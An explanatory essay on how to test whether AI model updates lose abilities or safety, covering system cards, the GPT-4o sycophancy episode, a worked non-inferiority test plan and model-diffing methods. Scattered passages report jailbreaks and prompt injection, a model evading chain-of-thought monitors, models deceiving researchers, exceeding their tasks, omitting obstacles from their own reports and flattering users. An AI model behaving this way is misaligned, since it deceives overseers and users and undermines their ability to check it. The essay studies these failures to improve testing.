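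OpenAI adapted its old text tests to include images. In tests on self-harm, erotic content and violence, it replaced up to two words per example with images, such as a picture of a knife for "kill". It also turned known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, into screenshots. The launch system refused 100% of screenshots of harmful requests, which was the company's target. That system combined the model with a separate refusal system, so the result doesn't show how well the model's own training carried over to images. Even a perfect score on 300 prompts, for example, would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 1%.

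For GPT-4V, OpenAI kept GPT-4's ratings for risks such as weapons development and self-replication without new tests, on the grounds that image input doesn't meaningfully change those abilities. That may well have been right, but OpenAI gave no data to support it. The quantitative tests it lists for GPT-4V cover refusals, bias, privacy and CAPTCHAs, but not text-only mathematics or programming.

The voice release came closer to a proper before-and-after test. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI converted its text safety tests to speech. It then compared the GPT-4o already in use, given text, with the new voice model, given text and given audio. This shows whether adding voice worsened the model's responses to text, and separately whether its safe behaviour with text carried over to audio. The old model answered 91% of harmless requests without refusing, compared with 89% for the new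 model given text and 91% given audio. On requests about nonviolent crime, 99% of the old model's replies were safe, compared with 97% for the new model given text and 100% given audio.

OpenAI gives no margins of error for these scores and doesn't say how many prompts it used. This makes it harder to judge its main conclusion, that refusals transferred well from text to audio, which is based on 95% of replies being safe by text and 93% by audio. With 500 prompts per channel, chance could easily produce that gap, but with more than about 1,100 it would be statistically significant, even if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. The appendix gives 99% and 100% for a measure with the same name, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

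OpenAI did less retesting of abilities by voice. It ran four tests of knowledge and common sense, but they compared the company's own synthetic voices with a more varied set of voices, not speech with text. On a separate set of 22 medical tests, all in text, the new model scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo on 21. OpenAI noted that further work was needed to establish whether those results extend to audio.

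In open-ended testing, the model in rare cases began to imitate the user's voice, a problem that no old text test could have found. OpenAI added a filter that ends the conversation when this happens. More than 100 outside testers also tried to make the model misbehave, and OpenAI turned some of their findings into quantitative tests. OpenAI also had anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the safeguards, an effect that tests with clean synthetic speech would miss.

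OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk using thresholds it had registered in advance. The voice version rated as low risk, and the text version just reached medium. Text from GPT-4o was no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. It makes sense to count those three in a risk rating, as with side effects in a drug trial, though they would be weak support for a claim that AI is more persuasive than people.

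### Browsers, terminals and other tools

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* lists three areas of risk: harmful tasks, the model's own mistakes, and prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page. It also includes a rule, fixed in advance, that OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk rating after safeguards was "medium" or below in areas such as cybersecurity and persuasion. The rule limits dangerous abilities, so it can't detect the loss of a useful ability or a small weakening of refusals.

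Adding a tool can make the old tests unsuitable. For deep research, which searches the web and writes long reports, OpenAI reran its standard safety tests but had to adapt several of them because the answers were longer and harder to grade. The adapted tests may be better, but their scores can't be compared with older ones unless OpenAI also runs the adapted tests on the older model.

When OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o-based model inside Operator with one based on o3, a reasoning model, it reran its refusal tests on the new Operator, the old Operator and o3 itself. The comparison with o3 comes closer to isolating the effect of training for computer use, while the comparison with the old Operator shows customers what will change for them. On threatening harassment, the new Operator replied safely 98% of the time, compared with 99% for o3 and 100% for the old Operator. On sexual content involving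 minors, the rates were 99%, 100% and 100%, in the same order. These differences may be noise, but readers can't tell without the number of prompts.

These were also tests of conversation, whereas an agent's main risk lies in its actions. Zhang and colleagues' results for GPT-4o-mini are a reason not to assume that a model's behavior in conversation predicts its behavior as an agent.

Later agents added several capabilities at once. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a product that combined deep research, Operator's browser, a terminal for running code, and access to outside data such as Google Drive. If a safeguard had weakened, a comparison with the earlier model couldn't have shown which addition was responsible.

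Anthropic's first computer-use release, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, also changed more than the model's ability to use computers. Its score on a test of fixing real software bugs rose from 33.4% to 49.0%. Anthropic kept the model at its existing safety level, arguing that computer use mainly lets a model apply skills it already has. Hahm and colleagues' experiment shows the weak point in that argument, because greater skill also makes a model better at harmful tasks.

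### "Not statistically significant" in 2026

GPT-5.5 Instant added no modality, but its card has the clearest statistics. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses an exact paired McNemar test to compare the model with GPT-5.3 Instant, which is the right kind of test for two versions of a model. The scores are the percentage of replies that were not unsafe in conversations chosen for their difficulty.

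| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 | Significant change from GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 92.1 | 95.9 | 92.5 | 93.4 | no |
| Nonviolent crime | 90.7 | 94.7 | 92.7 | 95.7 | no |
| Extremism | 100.0 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 94.3 | no |
| Hate | 92.3 | 85.2 | 90.4 | 82.7 | no |
| Self-harm | 83.6 | 93.6 | 88.4 | 87.8 | no |
| Gore | 84.4 | 76.6 | 86.7 | 70.3 | yes |
| Sexual content | 93.2 | 94.0 | 85.7 | 80.6 | yes |
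| Sexual content involving minors | 92.4 | 90.8 | 84.5 | 81.0 | no |

OpenAI released the model despite the two significant losses. It added a filter against graphic sexual content and further protections for users it believes may be under 18. It called the other six categories "comparable", which it defines as not significantly different. Under this "no harm detected" rule, a 7.7-point fall on hate counts as comparable.

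The extremism row shows how little a non-significant result can rule out. GPT-5.3 scored 100%, so every flip was a loss. When all the flips go one way, a two-sided exact test gives a p-value of 0.0625 for five flips and 0.03 for six. The 5.7-point fall wasn't significant, so at most five conversations flipped, and the test had fewer than about 90. (It could have been somewhat larger if OpenAI corrected for the number of categories, though it doesn't mention doing so.) With so few conversations, a true loss of 13 points would still be compatible with the data. At this flip rate, OpenAI would have needed about 880 to show that the loss was no more than two points.

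Testing each score separately also misses a pattern in the losses. OpenAI reports four more scores for requests with images and three for long conversations about mental health. All seven fell, most of them slightly, bringing the total to 13 declines among 15 scores. By the same rough calculation as for Qwen3.5-Omni's text scores, at least that many declines would occur by chance less than 0.4% of the time, so a small general decline fits the data better than "on par".

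The score in the last row of the table fell with every release, from 92.4% to 81.0%, although the latest drop wasn't statistically significant. Bio-creep would produce this pattern, but small tests could also produce it by chance.

When OpenAI tried the model on real users, however, it saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. The company says it will investigate why its two kinds of test disagree. The new model also made fewer factual errors. A measure of gender stereotyping worsened from 0.0072 to 0.0101, but OpenAI found no meaningful difference because the confidence intervals overlapped. That reasoning is mistaken. Two scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, because the standard error of their difference is smaller than the sum of their separate standard errors.

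For GPT-5.5, the larger model in the same family, OpenAI also described small losses on image tests as not significant. It dropped two earlier image tests, on illicit activity and attack planning, because its general tests of disallowed content measure the same harms. The general tests are a good substitute only if they include images.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for a fixed set of jailbreak attempts. The comparison with earlier GPT models exaggerates Astra's gain because attacking programs wrote the prompts to defeat those earlier models, a selection problem that OpenAI acknowledges. To check whether the improvement extended to new attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training.

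The card also discloses that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, a loss outside the model's main purpose. Developers monitor a reasoning model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Astra was better than Sol at controlling that text and less likely to put incriminating information in it, and it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. Testing behaviour alone would have shown Astra to be safer than Sol on nearly every measure.

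OpenAI dates and explains its later changes to the card, unlike most of the trialists whose articles the COMPare team checked. These changes include health scores revised because of a faulty test setup. OpenAI has also begun to apply much the same list of tests to smaller releases. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, both have sections on image input, jailbreaks, prompt injection, health, factual errors and alignment, meaning whether the model does what its developers and users intend. A standing list partly serves as prespecification, because readers can notice when a test disappears.

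OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November for professional work, coding and computer use. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that off-target tests showed weaker resistance to jailbreaks, and that OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse before launch. Scores on most alignment tests were similar to GPT-6 Astra's, but the new models more often left known obstacles out of reports on their own work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores therefore indicate a decline in alignment, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use. This makes even a well-powered comparison of two versions harder to interpret, because the test may no longer measure the same thing in both.

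### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

OpenAI's best-documented failure to catch an off-target change involved a general update, not a new modality. In April 2025 the company updated GPT‑4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

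The update combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company didn't publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

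Before the release, OpenAI had four kinds of evidence:

- The offline tests, which cover skills such as mathematics and coding as well as personality, generally looked good.
- A small group of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions on real traffic, and seemed to like it.
- The safety tests that could block a release looked mostly at harm by malicious users. Tests for deception and made-up facts mainly tracked progress.
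- Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none of them explicitly named sycophancy.

No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems. The company released the model on the strength of good test results, despite vague unease among its testers.

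People tend to like agreement, so the flattery itself probably raised the scores in OpenAI's user trial. A trial ten times larger would have given OpenAI more confidence in the wrong decision. OpenAI lacked a separate outcome that gets worse when flattery increases.

The testers' unease was an exploratory finding, and a quick follow-up test would have been the natural next step. OpenAI could have written 200 prompts in which a user proposes a bad idea and given them to both versions of the model. If the share of flattering replies had risen from 10% to 30%, a test of that size would almost certainly have detected it. This is easy to say in hindsight, because testers may also have felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, and OpenAI hasn't published how often that happens.

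OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see problems with the model's behavior, so it changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. Being able to restore it limited the damage to a few days, but by OpenAI's count 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users opt in to early versions, and list known limitations with each update. It had announced little about the April update because it expected the effects to be subtle.

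### GPT-6.1 Astra, a release that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026, tests outside an update's main purpose stopped its release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, the company expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. In internal tests, however, the model tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had confirmed the decision not to release the model.

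The public therefore knows what OpenAI decided and, in general terms, what went wrong, but not the scores, how they compared with GPT-6 Astra's, what the passing threshold was, or whether OpenAI set it before seeing the results. It is also unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra, released seven weeks later, is a repaired version of the shelved model. If it is, and it faced the same tests, its pass is weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt.

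The two cases are consistent with progress, from a company that overrode its testers to one that cancelled a major release. But they were chosen because they made news, so they can't establish how often off-target harms occur or how often tests catch them. In its account of the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI mentions five major updates to that model in ChatGPT. If the April update was one of the five and the only bad one, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from below 1% to about 72%. This assumes that somebody would have noticed any other failures. System cards have the opposite bias from news coverage, because developers mostly publish them for models they decided to release.

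### What regulators require when a model changes

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives them one way to comply. For the most powerful models, companies that sign the code must send regulators a report explaining why the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, are acceptable. They must update the report if they have reason to believe this justification "has been materially undermined", for example by further training or access to additional tools. If a company changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the changed version.

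Adding image input or a browser to such a model could therefore require a new assessment. But the trigger depends on the developer's judgement, and OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to be subtle. The trigger also covers only severe risks, so a model could become much worse at mathematics or French without requiring a new assessment.

The FDA's rules for medical devices, including software, also cover lost abilities. In general, a company with a cleared device must apply again before it makes a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". Software that learns from new data might need many such applications, so the FDA also accepts predetermined change control plans, in which the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what results would be good enough. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those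 changes according to the plan without applying again.

This applies prespecification to updates, and a regulator checks the thresholds before any results exist. The company also has to assess how its planned changes combine, which was the problem with the GPT-4o update. However, a plan can cover only changes that the company foresees and that keep the device's intended use. The developer of a program that sorts patients by their written symptoms could probably use a plan for routine retraining, but would probably have to file a new application to teach it to read X-rays as well.

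## A worked test plan for adding image input

A developer can combine the methods described so far into a plan of a few pages, and write and date it before the new version exists. The developer, model and results in the example below are invented. The company sells a text model that solves mathematics problems, writes code and works in ten languages besides English. The company wants to retrain the model's weights so that the model can also read images.

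### Outcomes and margins

The primary outcome is image understanding. The old version can't see pictures, so customers today use a separate captioning program to describe the picture, and the old version answers from the description. The developer compares the new version with this setup. The new version succeeds if it answers more questions correctly, with a one-sided p-value below 0.025, the chance of a false gain that the FDA accepts.

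The six secondary outcomes are abilities that must not fall by more than a fixed margin.

| Outcome | Test set | Score (higher is better) | Compared with | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image understanding (primary) | 1,300 questions about photographs, charts and documents | Correct answers | Old version with captions | A gain |
| Mathematics | 3,560 problems | Correct answers | Old version | No loss above 2 points |
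| Coding | 3,560 short programming tasks | Programs that pass hidden tests | Old version | No loss above 2 points |
| Instruction following | 3,560 prompts with checkable instructions, such as a word limit | Replies that obey every instruction | Old version | No loss above 2 points |
| Harmful requests | 3,560 typed requests | Requests refused | Old version | No loss above 1 point |
| Harmless requests | 3,560 requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen program | Requests answered | Old version | No loss above 2 points |
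| Other languages | 3,560 questions, 356 in each of ten languages | Correct answers | Old version | No loss above 2 points |

The margins are judgments about what customers would tolerate and can't be derived from statistics. The margin for harmful requests is tighter because the old version refuses about 97% of them. A two-point drop in that rate would raise the share answered from about 3% to about 5%, an increase of about two-thirds.

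The language questions are all different, because the answers to ten translations of one question would tend to flip together. With only 356 questions per language, the test could miss a loss of several points in Swahili if the other nine languages did not change. The developer therefore looks at each language separately in the exploratory sweep.

Another safety test covers harmful requests in which the danger comes from a picture. The old version has no score for comparison, so the developer sets an absolute limit of zero harmful answers to 300 such requests.

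The sweep consists of 100 other comparisons between the two versions, including scores by topic and language, the length and tone of replies, factual errors, and whether the model corrects users' mistakes. The developer cannot use any result from the sweep to support an advertised improvement, but can delay the release to run a new test if a result is worrying.

### How many questions the plan needs

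The formula for a non-inferiority test gives the size of each secondary test. With a flip rate of 10%, a two-point margin, a one-sided 5% threshold and 90% power, one outcome needs

*n* = 0.10 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.02² ≈ 2,140 questions

With six independent tests of that size, a harmless update would pass all of them only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). To raise this to 90%, the developer divides the 10% chance of a wrongful failure among the six tests, leaving each with 1.67%. The second number in the formula rises from 1.282 to 2.128:

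*n* = 0.10 × (1.645 + 2.128)² / 0.02² ≈ 3,560 questions

This works however the outcomes are correlated. The one-point margin for harmful requests would normally quadruple the number of requests needed, but two versions that both refuse nearly all of them seldom disagree. If they disagree on 2.5% of requests, 3,560 requests are again enough. For images, the developer expects more disagreement, on about 30% of questions, because the two systems work so differently. Detecting a five-point gain with 90% power then takes about 1,260 questions.

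Most public benchmarks are too small for this plan. With a 10% flip rate and 90% power, the 541 prompts in IFEval are enough for a margin of about four points, and the 164 problems in HumanEval+ are enough for a margin of about seven points. The developer needs 21,360 questions for the six secondary outcomes and has to write or buy many of them, particularly for coding.

Rare harms are even harder to measure. If the new version's true rate of harmful answers is *r*, the chance of seeing none in the 300 picture requests is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 1%, so seeing none rules out only rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. In general, zero harmful answers in *n* trials rules out rates above about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a harmful answer, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

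The zero-failure rule also rejects some good models. A version with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 would fail the 300-request test about a quarter of the time. The developer could allow one failure and still rule out a 1% rate, but would need about 470 requests.

These figures apply only to the kinds of request in the test. If attackers find a phrasing that wasn't included, its failure rate could be 100%.

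### Settings and scoring

Small choices about prompts and scoring can decide a result. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) used a simulation to test whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number mentioned earlier. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt wording, question and treatment of outliers, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have reported either conclusion by choosing the right combination.

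Researchers using Vaccaro's preregistration template therefore state the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the randomness settings, the limits on retries and output length, the rules for unreadable replies, and how many prompts they tried beforehand. The invented developer can use nearly all of this. The developer counts unreadable replies as wrong, since customers can't use them, but also reports them separately so that a change in answer format isn't mistaken for a lost ability. Such a format change may explain LLaVA-OneVision's score of zero on programming.

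When other models grade the replies, the plan also needs a rule for disagreements between them. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, had two models judge every answer and sent a round to a human whenever they disagreed on more than 25% of that round.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes another precaution, a null test that compares two sets of answers from the same model version. The true difference is zero, so a clear gap means something is wrong with the test.

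The second is to test with reasoning both on and off. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked no worse than after training on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. The invented developer runs the main tests with reasoning on, because most customers use it that way, and repeats the refusal tests with reasoning off in the sweep.

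### From results to decisions

The new version answers 71% of the image questions correctly, compared with 60% for the old version with captions. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about 8 to 14 points, so the new version succeeds on the primary outcome. It also gives no harmful answers to the 300 picture requests.

The secondary results are mixed. The table counts flips in each direction as losses and gains. An outcome passes if the lower end of its 90% interval stays within the margin, which matches the one-sided 5% test.

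| Outcome | Losses | Gains | Change in points | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 150 | 214 | +1.8 | +0.9 to +2.7 | Pass |
| Coding | 303 | 267 | −1.0 | −2.1 to +0.1 | Inconclusive |
| Instruction following | 240 | 130 | −3.1 | −4.0 to −2.2 | Fail |
| Harmful requests | 46 | 40 | −0.2 | −0.6 to +0.3 | Pass |
| Harmless requests | 150 | 116 | −1.0 | −1.7 to −0.2 | Pass |
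| Other languages | 165 | 207 | +1.2 | +0.3 to +2.1 | Pass |

**Improvements.** Because the primary outcome succeeded, the developer may test the six secondary outcomes for gains, using Holm's method with a total allowance of 2.5%. Mathematics has a one-sided p-value of about 0.0005, below the first threshold of 0.0042, so it counts as an improvement. Other languages have a p-value of 0.017, which would pass if this were the only test but is above the second threshold of 0.005. The developer can publish that score but shouldn't advertise an improvement in other languages.

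The new version probably answers slightly fewer harmless requests, since the whole interval for the change is below zero. The drop is within the margin, so it doesn't block release, but it belongs in the release notes.

The new version failed the instruction-following test. Even the most favourable end of the interval is a loss of 2.2 points, so the developer can't release this version as a replacement for the old one. A larger test would be very unlikely to change that.

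The coding test was inconclusive. Performance might be unchanged or might have dropped by slightly more than two points. The two versions disagreed on 16% of the tasks instead of the expected 10%, which widened the interval. Raising the acceptable drop to 2.1 points after seeing this result would remove the protection the margin is meant to provide, so an inconclusive result also blocks release.

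The developer could rerun the coding evaluation on new tasks. If the true change is zero, about 3,430 tasks would give a 90% chance of passing. If the true loss is one point, which is the best estimate, the same chance would take about 13,700. Since instruction following needs repair anyway, retraining is the better use of time.

The developer has to repeat all six tests on the retrained version with new questions, because the extra training in following instructions could have damaged mathematics. The earlier gain in mathematics was measured on a version that nobody will use, so the developer must show the gain again in the retrained version before advertising it. Even with new questions, a harmful version has up to nearly a 10% chance of passing in two attempts. To keep the total at 5%, the developer would have to test at the 2.5% level each time, with about 4,180 questions per outcome.

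In the meantime, the developer could send prompts with images to the new version and everything else to the old one. This would protect customers who use only text. Customers who send images would still get a model that is worse at following instructions, so the developer should tell them about the problem.

Nine of the 100 exploratory comparisons have p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about five. In one of the nine, the new version corrects users' factual mistakes less often. On 200 prompts, the old version alone corrected the mistake 30 times and the new version alone 12 times, a drop of nine percentage points (p = 0.008). Chance would produce about one result that strong in 100 comparisons, but the developer follows it up because the drop resembles the sycophancy that OpenAI's testers partly noticed in GPT-4o.

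Because of the winner's curse, the measured drop is probably larger than the true one. The follow-up therefore uses 900 new prompts, enough to detect a drop half the measured size with 90% power. It finds a five-point drop with a p-value below 0.001. The loss is real, so the developer tries to repair it along with instruction following and sets a margin for it in the next plan.

Kaplan took a similar approach. A first run covered seven tendencies, such as accepting human oversight. The overall score didn't change, but self-interest and acceptance of oversight did. Kaplan then wrote new questions for those two tendencies and reported only the results from those questions.

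### How prespecification has worked in AI evaluation

Researchers often use language models to label data, and they can reword the prompt until the labels support the conclusion they want. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers register the prompt and the analysis, then run them on the first suitable model released afterwards, so that they can't tune the prompt to that model.

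They tried this on two questions with known answers. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which is presumably zero. The other was how often the second of two daily food diaries had fewer calories, which was about half the time. They tested 11 combinations of prompts and settings, and counted a false finding when a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. When they moved to the next released model, 17 of 23 false findings disappeared on the first question and 32 of 44 on the second.

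Thomas and colleagues then followed their own advice and registered the study on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven false findings from the previous model did not carry over. With only seven cases, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 42% to almost 100%.

The low thresholds help explain the result. A fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time, so a false finding on the diary question that was pure luck would disappear about 69% of the time, close to the observed 73%. The next model therefore seems to protect against false findings much as a fresh set of questions does. Someone who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited an average of 14.5 days for a new model. A developer testing its own update doesn't have to wait, because it can date the plan before training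 ends.

Researchers don't always follow their plans. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) is a registered study of whether six models give doctors medical information that they withhold from patients. The models produced 3,600 answers to 60 scenarios. The registered plan was to have Claude Opus 4.6 evaluate every answer in detail and to exclude pilot data from the analysis. The main results instead use 785 scores, 540 from a pilot and 245 from the main run.

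Gringras also skipped a registered check of whether physicians agreed with the model's detailed evaluation. Only seven answers had scores from both the model and the physicians, on a scale where 0 means that nothing important is missing. The model's average was 1.43, and the two physicians' averages were 0.14 and 0.00. The physicians used a more lenient rubric, so this gap doesn't prove the model wrong, and seven answers are too few to show whether it was.

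One departure from the registered method changed a conclusion. In the analysis as run, all six models left out significantly more information than the study's threshold allowed. Under the registered method, which excluded empty replies, only five did.

IatroBench discloses all this in a table that lists each registered test beside the one actually run. It also reports that two of its eight predictions were not supported. The departures from the registered tests weaken the findings, but readers can judge by how much, which was rarely possible with the trials that the COMPare team checked.

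Most published AI results lack even the details needed for such a comparison. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public system that gathers results from many sources and flags what is missing. Among about 100,000 results for 5,816 models, 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. The system's framework includes preregistration but leaves commitments made before a test to separate registries. To check whether a developer kept to its plan, a reader would still have to find the plan and compare it with the reported results.

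### Slower releases and training to the test

Developers may object to the time this plan takes, most of which goes into writing thousands of good questions and replacing them after a failed attempt. Writing the plan itself takes little time, and the developer can reuse most of it for the next update. Running the questions is also quick for a model that answers in seconds. But long agent tasks can take hours each, so running 3,560 of them may be impractical.

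A developer that can't run the full plan can widen the margin from two points to three, which cuts the number of questions needed from 3,560 to about 1,580. It can also name fewer secondary outcomes. Both choices weaken the protection openly, whereas releasing the model because a small test found no significant loss hides the same weakness.

The second objection is that the training team could use a published list to improve the six scores while neglecting everything else. Kaplan cites a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which a model learned to cheat on its training rewards and then misbehaved more widely. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

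A developer can reduce this risk by publishing the outcomes, margins and scoring rules while keeping the questions secret. Before the test, it can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the question file, a short code that stops matching if anyone changes a question. People outside the training team should write the questions, and each release should get new ones. The sweep can test the same skills in different forms, such as refusals in agent tasks as well as in chat. If the listed score rises while scores on the other forms fall, the team has probably trained to the test.

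Some training towards the list is welcome. The plan has worked if the developer responds to the failed test by teaching the model to follow instructions better in general.

### Harms that nobody listed

The objection that a plan misses unlisted harms is the strongest of the three, because even 100 comparisons cover only what somebody thought to measure. Several recent methods compare two versions of a model without a fixed list, but they differ in how much they reveal.

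The most sensitive tests show only that something changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues repeatedly ask a model for a single token and track the probabilities it assigns. This method can detect a single step of further training and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier ones. *Betting against the simulator* (2026) compares a service's replies with those of a known model to the same prompts. Its test raised false alarms in at most 5.3% of runs, close to the 5% it was designed for. When the comparison used replies to random prompts instead of the same ones, every run produced a false alarm. These tests are useful to customers who suspect that a provider has silently replaced a model, but less useful to a developer that has just retrained its own model and already knows that it changed.

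Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, describe a method that puts the differences into words:

1. Group thousands of prompts by topic and collect replies from both versions.
2. Show a strong language model about 20 replies from each version on one topic, and ask it to describe how they differ.
3. Give that description to a second model, along with new replies from unnamed versions, and ask it to rate which version wrote each one.
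4. Keep the description if the ratings separate the two versions better than chance, using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to limit false discoveries to 5%.

The third step, testing the description on new replies, matters most because a language model asked to find a difference will usually describe one whether or not it exists. This is the same precaution as following up a lead with fresh data.

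The results suggest that the method can find side effects that standard tests miss. Pope and colleagues compared a small Llama model with a copy in which engineers had changed ten facts by editing the weights directly. A standard yes-or-no personality test showed almost no difference between the two, but the method confirmed an average of 41 of 135 proposed differences on personality prompts. The edited model tended to drift into discussing Albanian and Soviet politics, and one of the edited facts concerned the Albanian capital.

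They also studied a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 proposed differences on personality prompts passed, but about 10 of 50 did on prompts that asked the model to finish a sentence, mostly because the model gave vaguer or less accurate answers. A developer who used only the personality prompts would have missed these differences.

The zero out of 135 is encouraging, but it isn't a measured false-alarm rate, because the two models differed. The 5% limit also doesn't apply to every detail of a confirmed description, since a description can pass because one part is right, even if the rest is wrong. A developer can check the false-alarm rate with Kaplan's null test, which runs the whole procedure on two sets of replies from the old version and costs only about nine cents per proposed difference.

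Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two methods of this kind on 1,000 real prompts from chatbot users. Both found undocumented changes between two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The newer release used tables in 13.9% of replies, up from 0.7%, an increase the researchers confirmed by counting. But both methods missed a trait planted in another model, which had learned to assume its user was a woman. Few of the prompts were likely to bring out this assumption, so the replies contained almost no sign of it. Kempf and colleagues conclude that the methods aren't ready to serve as safety audits on their own.

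Looking inside the model might reveal such hidden changes. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that two versions give to every possible next token. These scores can shift even on text unrelated to the changed behaviour. Other methods look for internal features that exist in only one version. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that these methods can mistake an old feature for a new one when further training has only changed how the model represents it.

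None of these methods reliably detects rare harms. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a comparison on 1,000 prompts has less than a 10% chance of containing even one example, and a single example wouldn't stand out as a pattern. In a service with a million conversations a day, the same failure would occur about 100 times daily.

The invented developer therefore extends the plan beyond release. It first gives the new version to 1% of customers, keeps the old one ready to restore, and decides in advance which complaints and measurements would make it switch back. At 10,000 conversations a day, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has about a 95% chance of happening at least once within three days, though somebody would still have to notice it.
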